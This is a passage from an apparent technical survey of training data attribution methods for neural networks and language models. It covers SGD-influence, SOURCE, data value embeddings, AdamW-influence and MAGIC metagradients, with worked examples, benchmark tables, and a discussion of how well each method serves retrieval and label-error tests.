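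Let δₜ be this difference at step t, and suppose the example appears once, alone, at step s. Leaving it out creates a difference of η_s∇L(z; θ_s). From then on, both runs use the same examples but start each step from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ by about Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of that step's batch. Therefore

δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ

Applying this rule to every later step, up to the final parameters θ_T, gives

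δ_T ≈ (I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) … (I − η_s₊₁H_s₊₁) η_s ∇L(z; θ_s)

The dot product with the query's final gradient is the estimated effect on the query's loss. If the example appears in several epochs, each appearance adds one such term.

The three-point line shows how much the product matters. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.05 and uses one point at a time, in the order (2, 2), (3, 6), (1, 1). The curvatures of the last two losses are 18 and 2, so their factors are 1 − 0.05 × 18 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9. The table compares this run with one that skips (2, 2).

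| Step | Point | θ in the actual run | θ without (2, 2) | Difference | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 0.400 | 0.000 | −0.400 | – |
| 2 | (3, 6) | 1.840 | 1.800 | −0.040 | 0.1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.756 | 1.720 | −0.036 | 0.9 |

For the query (4, 4), the best value of θ is 1. The first step, on (2, 2), moves θ towards 1 and lowers the query's loss from 16 to 5.76, so (2, 2) gets a TracIn score of +12.80. But the step on (3, 6) takes θ well past 1 and removes nine-tenths of the difference in θ between the runs with and without (2, 2). Without (2, 2), the run ends slightly closer to 1, and the final loss is 8.29 instead of 9.14. The exact effect is therefore −0.85, and SGD-influence gives −0.87. TracIn's score has the wrong sign and is about 15 times too large in magnitude.

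Here the formula gives the change in θ exactly, because the losses are quadratic and each point appears once. When an example appears repeatedly, the formula is no longer exact, because the Hessians include the example's own curvature, which would be absent from a run without it. For the line stopped at θ = 0.791 after two steps of ordinary gradient descent, leaving (3, 6) out of both steps changes θ by −0.601. SGD-influence estimates this change as −0.536, and the undamped influence function estimates it as −0.777.

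Over many epochs, this error can make an essential example look unimportant. In the earlier model with two examples, A and B, only B teaches the parameter b, which starts at 0 and should reach 1. With a learning rate of 0.05, b is 0.651 after 10 steps and 0.995 after 50. Without B, it would stay at 0. SGD-influence predicts that removing B would change b by −0.387 after 10 steps but by only −0.029 after 50. After long training, it therefore misses B's importance, as influence functions do, even though it follows every step. TracIn, if computed from the exact fall in loss at each step, would attribute almost the whole improvement to B.

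Hara and colleagues work backwards through training to avoid following a separate δ for every example. They start with the query's final gradient u, take its dot product with the gradients of the examples in the last batch, replace u with u − ηHu, and continue to the batch before. One pass back through training scores every training example for one query, with one Hessian-vector product per step. Each query needs its own pass, and the method needs the parameters from every step, which would take up about 5 terabytes for GPT-2 small and 10,000 steps.

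### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduce this to a few checkpoints. Their method, SOURCE, starts from the observation that the long product becomes simple if the Hessian H, the example's gradient g and the learning rate η don't change. Adding up the contributions from K steps then gives, apart from a constant factor,

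r = (I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

With enough steps, the exponential vanishes wherever the curvature is positive, leaving the influence function.

In a real run, the Hessian and gradients change, so SOURCE divides training into segments and uses averages within each one. An effect from an earlier segment also has to pass through the later ones, and each of these multiplies it by S = e^(−ηKH). With three segments, the total is

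r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁

A segment with a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps has ηK = 10. In a direction with curvature 1, the segment multiplies the gradient by almost exactly 1, as the inverse Hessian would, and removes nearly all of any earlier effect. In a direction with curvature 0.01, the inverse Hessian would multiply the gradient by 100, but the segment multiplies it by only 9.5 because training has had too little time to move far, and 90% of any earlier effect remains.

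These multipliers are close to 1/(c + 1/(ηK)), where c is the curvature, so a single segment acts much like a damped influence function. The damping term, 1/(ηK), comes from the learning rate η and the length of training K, so no one has to choose it separately.

SOURCE makes three assumptions to get this far:

1. Within a segment, the average Hessian and each example's average gradient stay the same, and the average learning rate can replace the actual ones.
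2. The Hessians and gradients at different steps are statistically independent. This isn't strictly true, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous one left.
3. An example is equally likely to appear at any step in a segment. SOURCE therefore estimates the average effect over possible batch orders, not the effect in one particular order.

The practical version also uses EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment, so with three segments it takes only three times as much.

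Hydra is a version of SGD-influence that avoids Hessians by replacing every factor in the product with 1. In the three-step example, Hydra would give −9.68 instead of −0.87. Bae and colleagues compared the methods on a small network trained on FashionMNIST, and the table gives the LDS for random halves of the data.

| Method | One model | Average over 10 models |
|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
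| TracIn, six checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function, EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE with one model does about as well as influence functions averaged over ten models. Some of its lead may come from damping, because Bae and colleagues used almost no damping for the influence functions. SOURCE also had the highest LDS on every other task, including fine-tuned language models, except ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. Even there, it was better at finding training images whose removal changed a prediction.

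SOURCE's advantage was clearer where training was far from a minimum. When Bae and colleagues trained networks on noisy data for only three epochs, influence functions did worse than TracIn, while SOURCE remained the most accurate. They also trained networks on one data set and then another, and asked how the first set affected the final model. SOURCE can treat the two stages as separate segments, but influence functions cannot, so Bae and colleagues had to combine the data sets to use them. SOURCE again did better than influence functions.

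SOURCE requires checkpoints and training settings, which developers often don't publish. It also assumes that the Hessian and gradients stay roughly stable within each segment of the run. This may not hold when training a large language model from scratch, because both can change drastically. Using more segments would help but require more computation.

### Data value embeddings

SOURCE averages over an example's possible positions in training, so its estimates can't show whether the example mattered more because it came early or late. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) keeps the exact order. It estimates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the query's final loss when one example is removed from one particular step and the data at every other step stays the same. Two identical examples can therefore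 have different effects if they appear at different steps. The −0.85 in the three-step run is a leave-one-out effect of this type.

They estimate it with the SGD-influence product but reorganize the calculation. For each training example, they compute the part that doesn't depend on the query, which they call its data value embedding. The estimated effect on any query is the dot product of this embedding with the query's final gradient, so they can handle new queries without going through the run again.

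To compute the embeddings without Hessian-vector products, they replace each batch's Hessian with the sum of ggᵀ over its examples, where g is an example's gradient. This is a rougher substitute than the Gauss–Newton matrix described earlier, because it uses the actual labels instead of the model's predictions. The embedding of example i, used at step s, then becomes

eᵢ = η_s [gᵢ − Σⱼ (gⱼ · gᵢ) eⱼ]

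where the sum covers all examples used at later steps. The embeddings in the last step are just the gradients times the learning rate, and the program works backwards from there. It doesn't have to compare every pair of examples, because it can collect the sum in one matrix, M = Σⱼ eⱼgⱼᵀ, and compute each embedding as η_s(gᵢ − Mgᵢ).

The formula also shows how later data can replace earlier data. If an early text and many later texts are about quantum computing, their gradients are similar, and each later text reduces the early text's embedding. The early text keeps most of its influence if no similar text follows.

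For large models, Wang and colleagues compress the gradients by random projection and treat each layer separately, which keeps M small. They tested the method on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Their method processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGra, and both stored about 170 gigabytes. It is faster because it saves the compressed gradients during training, whereas LoGra recomputes them on the final model. Someone who has only the finished model therefore can't get this speedup.

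On a small MNIST network, the embeddings ranked examples much as exact retraining did, whether an example was left out of one epoch or all three. Influence functions agreed only weakly with exact retraining.

The theory is less settled. Hara and colleagues proved that the error of SGD-influence stays bounded for smooth, strongly convex losses, but for other losses their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues found a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training, but they assume the learning rate and the curvature both shrink during training. Their schedule also keeps the sum of the learning rates within a fixed limit, however many steps there are.

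In the Pythia run, the embeddings showed three phases. Data from the very beginning had a large influence on the final model, data from the long stretch that followed had little, and influence then rose steadily towards the end. Early gradients are large enough for their effects to survive the rest of training, while data from the middle of the run has smaller gradients, and many later steps weaken its effect.

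Wang and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice by choosing training batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set. Choosing data only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing it throughout. Choosing it only in the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit. These results support the overall pattern, but not the accuracy of individual scores.

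### Correcting for the optimizer

All the formulas for SGD-influence and data value embeddings assume plain gradient descent, while most language models train with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this and other approximations matter. They distinguish three sources of error:

- **The training setup:** the formula describes a different procedure from the one that produced the model, for example a different optimizer.
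- **The algorithm:** the formula follows the effect of removing an example only to first order.
- **The system:** rounding and small random differences between GPU computations change the results. Even exact retraining has this error, and it was small in their experiments.

AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, m for the gradient and v for its square. Leaving aside a correction for the first steps, each update is

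θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η m / (√v + ε)

where λ is the weight decay and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Removing an example changes m and v as well as θ, and both carry the change into later steps.

AdamW can give a very different result from plain gradient descent. If a parameter's batch gradient is 3 in the first step and one example contributes 1 of it, removing that example changes a plain gradient step from 3η to 2η. AdamW's first step divides the gradient by its absolute value, so the parameter moves by η with or without the example. The example then influences training only through m and v in later steps.

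Deng and colleagues derived an estimator, AdamW-influence, that tracks changes in θ, m and v together. It takes about three times as much computation and working memory as the version for plain gradient descent. Random projection no longer works because it mixes the parameters, and AdamW scales each one separately. Deng and colleagues instead keep the gradients of a random selection of parameters and, for language models, average the results over ten selections.

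The table shows the rank correlation with exact trajectory-specific retraining. All the models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
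| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction roughly doubles the correlation for both language models. A reverse test confirms that the gain comes from matching the formula to the optimizer. When Deng and colleagues trained the multilayer perceptron with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047.

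However, these runs were very short. The GPT-2 runs in the table took 48 steps and the Llama runs 64, and each language-model result is based on 50 removed examples. The results show that the optimizer matters a great deal, but they don't show that AdamW-influence would be accurate over a full training run.

### Why the error builds up

Once the formula matches the optimizer, almost all the remaining error comes from the estimated change in the final parameters. At each step, the estimator treats the update as a linear function of the small difference between the two runs. Deng and colleagues show that this leaves an error in each parameter of roughly

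η (‖δ‖²/√v + (Hδ)²/v)

where δ is the estimated difference between the runs and (Hδ) is the entry of Hδ for that parameter. The first term comes from changes in the loss's curvature, and the second comes from the way AdamW divides by √v.

The learning rate η enters this formula twice, because δ is roughly proportional to η. If nothing else changes, halving the learning rate halves δ and reduces the error at each step to about an eighth, or to about a quarter relative to δ. Errors add up over all the steps after an example is used, so examples from early in the run have the least reliable scores.

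The GPT-2 results show both effects. Doubling the number of training blocks, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96, reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 10⁻⁵. For examples used in the last few steps of the MNIST runs, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

Deng and colleagues summed the formula for the error over the run for each of 4,992 training examples and compared the totals with the actual errors. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.89 for two MNIST networks at two learning rates. The calculation takes one extra Hessian-vector product per step, so a user could identify the least reliable scores without retraining.

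### Choosing data over a short horizon

The build-up of error matters when choosing training data. Offline selection scores all the data using a completed run, then trains a new model on the best examples. Online selection scores a few candidates at each training step and trains on the best ones in that step. Deng and colleagues predict each candidate's effect on the validation loss K steps ahead. With K = 0, the score covers only the immediate step. A larger K includes more of the candidate's later effect, but also more error.

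The best K should therefore be larger when the learning rate is smaller. Tests with a multilayer perceptron on MNIST supported this. Of the values 2, 5, 10 and 25, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half the candidates from Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and tested it on questions in several languages. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training only a small number of added parameters.

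| Selection method | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 1.955 |
| SGD formula, online | 2.029 | 1.810 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.868 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 | 1.764 |

Matching the optimizer and selecting online both helped in each case. The gain from online selection may come partly from its shorter horizon and partly from scoring candidates with the current model, whereas offline selection relies on an earlier run with different data. When the model trained on about 80% of the candidates instead of half, online and offline AdamW-influence were nearly tied, at 1.933 and 1.939 for full fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues expect offline selection to remain competitive when the learning rate is low or the run is short. They didn't include random selection in these comparisons, so the figures don't show how much any method gains over it.

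## Differentiating exactly through a training run

Training is a long chain of calculations, and a computer can differentiate through all of them. This gives the exact derivative of a query with respect to every data weight, for any optimizer and whether or not training has reached a minimum. Researchers call a derivative through a training run a metagradient. It avoids the errors of the approximate trajectory methods, but using it to predict the effect of removing an example still assumes that the query changes linearly as the example's weight falls to zero.

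### An exact slope and an inexact prediction

Take the three-point line after two steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, and let w be the weight of (3, 6). The run ends at

θ(w) = 0.19 + 0.666w − 0.0648w²

which is 0.791 when w is 1. The slope for the query (4, 4) comes from working backwards.

1. At the end of the run, the slope of the query's loss with respect to θ is −6.68.
2. Raising w in the second step raises θ at a rate of 0.277, which contributes −6.68 × 0.277 = −1.85.
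3. A small change in θ before the second step is 0.72 times as large after it, so the slope with respect to the earlier θ is −6.68 × 0.72 = −4.81.
4. Raising w in the first step raises θ at a rate of 0.36, which contributes −4.81 × 0.36 = −1.73.

The total, −3.58, is the exact derivative. It predicts that lowering the weight to 0.9 will raise the loss by 0.36, and the actual rise is 0.41. For full removal it predicts a rise of 3.58, but the loss rises by 9.80.

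For plain gradient descent, this is the same calculation as SGD-influence, so one backward pass scores every training example. But that pass needs the parameters from every training step.

### Rebuilding the run from checkpoints

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this storage problem with an algorithm called REPLAY. Ordinary automatic differentiation stores the result of every operation, which takes terabytes even for a small network trained on MNIST. Storing only the state after each training step takes less space, but still too much for a large model. With Adam, a state contains the parameters and two running averages for each parameter, so 10,000 states of GPT-2 small would take up about 15 terabytes.

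REPLAY stores a few states and recomputes the others when it needs them. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides it into k shorter segments in the same way, and does the same to the last of those until it has k consecutive states in memory. It differentiates backwards through these states, deletes them, and recomputes the states just before them.

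For T steps, this requires storing about k logₖ(T) states and running training 1 + logₖ(T) times, in addition to differentiating each step. With 10,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 40 states and five runs. For GPT-2 small, the 40 states would need 60 gigabytes. Raising k to 100 reduces the number of runs to three but requires storing about 200 states.

The rebuilt states must match the original ones, so every random choice has to stay fixed, and the derivative describes one particular run.

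### Why training has to be smooth

Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training runs are often infinite and generally unhelpful. To be useful, a metagradient has to stay nearly constant under small changes to the data weights, so that doubling such a change roughly doubles its effect. They call training metasmooth when its metagradients have this property.

Measuring metasmoothness takes three training runs: one on the original data, one with a small change to the data, and one with twice that change. Each parameter counts as +1 if the first and second halves of the change moved it in the same direction, and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The score is the average of these values, weighted by how far each parameter moved between the first and third runs. If one parameter goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.3 and another goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.1, the score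 is (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5.

ResNet-9's smoothness score improved with a wider network, scaled-down final outputs, and batch normalization (which standardizes a layer's values) placed before the activation function instead of after it. The smoothest networks were not always the most accurate, but they lost little accuracy.

Adam needs a further change because it divides by √v, where v is the running average of the squared gradient. The derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which grows without limit as v approaches zero. At v = 10⁻¹², it is 500,000. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ under the square root reduces the derivative to about 500.

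Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simple workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the rest. This leaves out the influence of the data used in those first steps. All these changes must be in place before training starts, so someone who has already trained a model in the standard way may have to retrain it to get useful metagradients.

### How accurate MAGIC is

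MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's estimator, uses REPLAY to compute the slopes for a query, then adds up the slopes of the removed examples. They tested it by retraining without random subsets of the data, keeping all random choices fixed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC's LDS for ResNet-9 was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on about 300,000 instructions and answers, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

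MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by at least an order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same graph. But the test favours MAGIC in one respect, because it uses the results of a single run, whereas TRAK is designed to predict the average result over many runs.

MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and a different training recipe. The average LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model fine-tuned on short stories, LDS stayed above 0.99 at both levels. That model trained for only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, which probably kept the effects of removing data close to linear.

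Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as optimal, in a sense, among linear predictors, which is true for very small changes in the data weights. For larger removals, another linear predictor can be more accurate. For example, a datamodel fitted to enough models, each retrained without 20% of the data, would have the lowest average squared error of any linear predictor for removals of that size, although it would take far more training runs than MAGIC.

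### Adding higher-order terms

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) objects that any method that adds up separate effects has an error that more computation can't reduce. Gunn adds that such a method can do well on random removals and badly when someone removes many closely related examples.

His alternative keeps higher-order terms of the Taylor series in the data weights. In the two-step example, the straight line predicted a rise of 3.58, while the actual rise was 9.80. Adding the second-order term brings the prediction to 8.62, and adding the third brings it to 9.73.

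Computing every higher-order term separately is impossible for a large data set, because even at second order there is a term for each pair of examples. Gunn instead changes all the data weights at once in a random direction and carries the first few derivatives along that direction forward through training. Repeating this for many random directions gives enough information to estimate the effect of removing any small group of examples. The method doesn't need the queries in advance, whereas MAGIC needs each one before its backward pass starts.

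Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much computation and storage. He tested the method on microgpt, a tiny language model trained on a list of names, by predicting what the loss on "max" would be if the 18 names containing the letter x were removed from the list. With 500 random directions, the higher-order predictions were more accurate than the straight-line prediction, but they required hundreds of times as much computation as training. The experiment does not show whether the terms shrink as quickly in larger models.

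### Sharing the computation among queries

With MAGIC, one query takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom report that one query takes 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. However, TRAK and EK-FAC take roughly the same time for many queries as for one, so they become faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. For 500 queries, MAGIC would take about five days on one GPU.

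Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by measuring influence on combinations of queries. A backward pass can start from any weighted sum of the queries' final gradients, and it returns the same weighted sum of the influences on those queries. Computing the influences on the average loss over 500 test items therefore takes one pass.

To estimate the influences on each query separately, they measure B combinations and approximate each query's influences by the closest mixture of the results. Finding these mixtures takes one extra pass forwards through training for each combination.

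The best combinations of queries to measure depend on whether the goal is a low relative error or a high correlation with the true influences. Suppose four training examples have influences of 100, −100, 0 and 0 on one query and 0, 0, 1 and −1 on another, and there is time for only one backward pass. Measuring the first query alone gives a relative error of 1% across both queries. But it gives no information about the second query, so the average correlation is only 0.5. Measuring the first query plus 100 times the second raises the average correlation to 0.71, but it also raises the relative error to 71%.

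Chen and colleagues developed MAGE to recover the values, so it concentrates on the directions in which the queries' gradients are largest. They developed SPELL to achieve a high LDS, which counts every query equally, so it gives more weight to queries with small influences. The sizes of these influences are unknown at first, so SPELL updates its estimates after each pass.

The table shows the results for 500 queries. A relative error of 0 is perfect, and estimating every influence as zero would give 1. The LDS is for removing 1% of the data.

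| Backward passes | Method | Error, CIFAR-10 | LDS, CIFAR-10 | Error, stories | LDS, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 50 | Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 100 | MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 100 | Random combinations | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
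| 500 | MAGIC | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

SPELL reaches about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the passes. This is efficient, but it loses most of the accuracy that made MAGIC attractive. MAGE recovers the values much better than SPELL but ranks subsets slightly worse than random combinations do.

These differences are large because some queries respond far more to the data than others. On CIFAR-10, the queries' influences ranged in size over more than eight orders of magnitude. With 500 passes for 1,000 queries, MAGE had a relative error below 0.5%, yet its LDS was only 0.35 for the quarter of queries with the smallest influences. SPELL reached 0.59 for the same queries and MAGIC 0.88, so these small influences were predictable. The size of a query's final gradient almost perfectly indicated the size of its influences, so a user can check for this imbalance before choosing a method.

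### Language models trained from scratch

The language models in these MAGIC tests started from pretrained parameters. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to models with 86 million and 152 million parameters learning arithmetic from scratch. It used the first open-source implementation of MAGIC, which Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released in the software library *Bergson*.

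Half of the training data was web text, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic in four families: worked examples, single-operation facts, descriptions in words, and code. The data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. Lee and colleagues kept 200 add-then-multiply problems as a test, and the queries were the model's losses on such problems. Each training example was a block of 512 tokens (words, digits or other short pieces of text).

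For the smaller model, they first differentiated through all 30,518 training steps. The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step as they worked backwards. At 0.45%, it grows tenfold about every 510 steps, or by more than 50 orders of magnitude over the run. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent numbers above about 3 × 10³⁸, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a limit on the size of the metagradient. All the scores were finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retrainings, so neither is distinguishable from zero, though a moderate correlation is also possible. With the limit, the scores are also no longer exact derivatives. More precise arithmetic would avoid the overflow, but derivatives that large could not sensibly predict the effect of removing a block.

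Increasing the constant under Adam's square root to 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻² did not help either. The model then solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 under the usual settings. No tested setting both preserved learning and made the full-run scores stable.

They had much more success with short windows. Each window starts from a saved checkpoint, trains on new blocks, and measures the influence of only those blocks. The table shows the LDS for removing 1% of the blocks.

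| Model | Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 86 million | 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 86 million | 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 86 million | 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 86 million | 400 | 256 | −0.08 |
| 152 million | 100 | 512 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Over 400 steps, growth of 0.45% per step multiplies the metagradient by only about six, so overflow can't explain the failure there. The linear approximation probably stopped matching the effect of removing blocks. Batch size may also matter, because a window with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of only 0.08. Lee and colleagues often changed the number of steps and the batch size together, so their results don't separate the two effects.

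The larger model learned the task over its four windows. It solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the test problems at the start of the successive windows. MAGIC's LDS was 0.99 in three of them and 0.86 in the second, when the skill was just appearing. The dot product of gradients from a single checkpoint had an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21 on the six windows where Lee and colleagues compared it with MAGIC. They didn't obtain scores from stronger approximate methods, including SOURCE, within their computing budget, so it's unclear how much of MAGIC's lead depends on exact differentiation.

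A short window also leaves out how a block's effect changes later in training. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used metagradients to choose data weights for reward models, which predict the responses people will prefer. Dividing training into 10 or 20 segments worked in the paper's experiments, but segments of one or a few steps gave significantly worse results.

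### Single blocks and families of data

Lee and colleagues also compared how the same blocks ranked in windows with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, even though the rankings predicted the results of retraining well within their own windows. Most of a block's measured influence was therefore specific to one run.

Averaging scores over seeds should recover what the runs have in common, but it would take many seeds. If the scores from two seeds have a correlation of 0.05, the averages from two sets of 76 seeds would have a correlation of about 0.8. A single exact ranking is therefore nearly useless for choosing blocks for a future model.

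The patterns across families were much more stable. During learning, worked examples and single-operation facts were generally about two to three times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and about as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. The average scores of these families were close to zero, although some of their blocks had large effects in each direction.

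To test how much the model depended on each family, Lee and colleagues removed whole families and trained on the remaining data for eight epochs. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of blocks at random. Without single-operation facts, it solved 126. Removing code or descriptions in words made little difference.

The four families ranked in the same order in this test as they did by share of the most helpful blocks. With only four families, this had a 1 in 24 chance of happening by accident. Worked examples also share the format of the test problems, so some of their importance may come from teaching the format. A family's share of the extreme scores may be a useful sign of its importance, but the average scores, which were near zero, did not predict that the model would fail without worked examples.

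### What remains of the near-optimal claim

MAGIC's predictions for one particular run are close to the best possible when a small random part of the data is removed and the training method keeps the slope stable. It can work well beyond 100 steps. It gave good results on CIFAR-10 networks trained from random initial parameters for 600 steps in the original test and 2,000 in the later one. Smoothness probably matters more than the number of steps, but the language-model tests did not show how to achieve it over a full run.

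MAGIC still relies on a first-order prediction, like the approximate trajectory methods that Deng and colleagues analysed. Exact differentiation gives the right slope, but finding out how far the prediction can be trusted for any new training run still requires retraining some models without part of the data.

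## How well the estimators serve practical tasks

Most people who use influence scores want to find the documents that influenced an answer, the wrong labels in a data set, or the examples to change so that a model behaves differently, rather than to know the loss after retraining for its own sake. Each use has its own test, and an estimator that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Why the tests disagree

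If ten documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it, a perfect leave-one-out estimator gives all ten a score of zero, as it does for duplicates. It would therefore fail a retrieval test, which checks whether the supporting documents rank highest.

But a keyword search could find all ten without using the model. The usual baseline is BM25, a search formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, with more weight for rare words and a correction for document length. BM25 would return the same ten documents even for a model that had never trained on them.

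Tests of label-error detection are easier. These tests usually rank each training example by its influence on its own loss. If the estimator omits the Hessian, this influence is the squared length of the example's gradient. For a classifier with the usual loss, −log p, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. If p is 0.05 for a wrong label and 0.95 for a correct one, this factor alone makes the wrong label's score 361 times as large. A crude estimator can therefore find bad labels, and so can the probability alone. This is probably why the best detector in the comparison by Sharchilev and colleagues did not estimate influence. But success on this test doesn't show that an estimator can link a training example to a different item.

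Intervention tests change the highest-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure its behaviour. They come closest to what users want, but they test the ranking and the type of change together. If deleting the chosen examples has no effect, the ranking may be wrong, or the remaining data may produce the same behaviour.

### Finding grammar and facts in the training data

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a retrieval test that also checks where the model learned its answers. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

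1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and find the training sentences that contain it. These are the target sentences.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without the target sentences.
3. Keep only the queries that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
4. Score a sample of about 5 million training sentences and count how many of the top ten are target sentences.

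Each grammar query is a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score is its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. This subtraction cancels much of the effect of the words the two sentences have in common. The table shows the average share of target sentences in the top ten for the largest model.

| Property | Queries | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
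|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "Which" next to its noun ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Words that need a negative context ("anymore") | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best of the three on every construction. BM25, a keyword search, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, did about as well as K-FAC on "which" questions, and did worse on the other two. Reflexive pronouns were easy for BM25 because Sindlinger and colleagues identified the target sentences by looking for the pronouns themselves, and the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun.

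Some of K-FAC's success may reflect shared wording rather than what the model learned. When K-FAC retrieved a target sentence for a reflexive or a "which" question, the sentence contained the query's key word more than 96% of the time. For these two constructions, K-FAC was also only slightly better at finding target sentences for queries that the model had learned from those sentences than for other queries.

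Facts were harder. The queries were about relations between two entities, such as a country and its capital, and the target sentences mentioned both entities. TrackStar did best: at most 26% of its top ten results were target sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia, and 35% for one trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. K-FAC did nearly as well, and gradient similarity again did worst.

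BM25 scored lower on facts than the best influence method, but the scoring rule put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the names of the countries, so BM25 gives a higher score to any sentence that mentions France. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. They also cite earlier work by Chang and colleagues, in which BM25 beat TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact.

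The percentages are approximate. In a hand-checked sample for "which" questions, 62% of the sentences the filter selected had the construction, and the filter found 62% of the sentences that had it. Even a perfect estimator might therefore score below 100%. The study also used a single seed for each model size.

### A benchmark of invented facts

It is hard to know which documents taught a model a real fact, so Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented the facts for their benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. The benchmark, released in October 2026, uses Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

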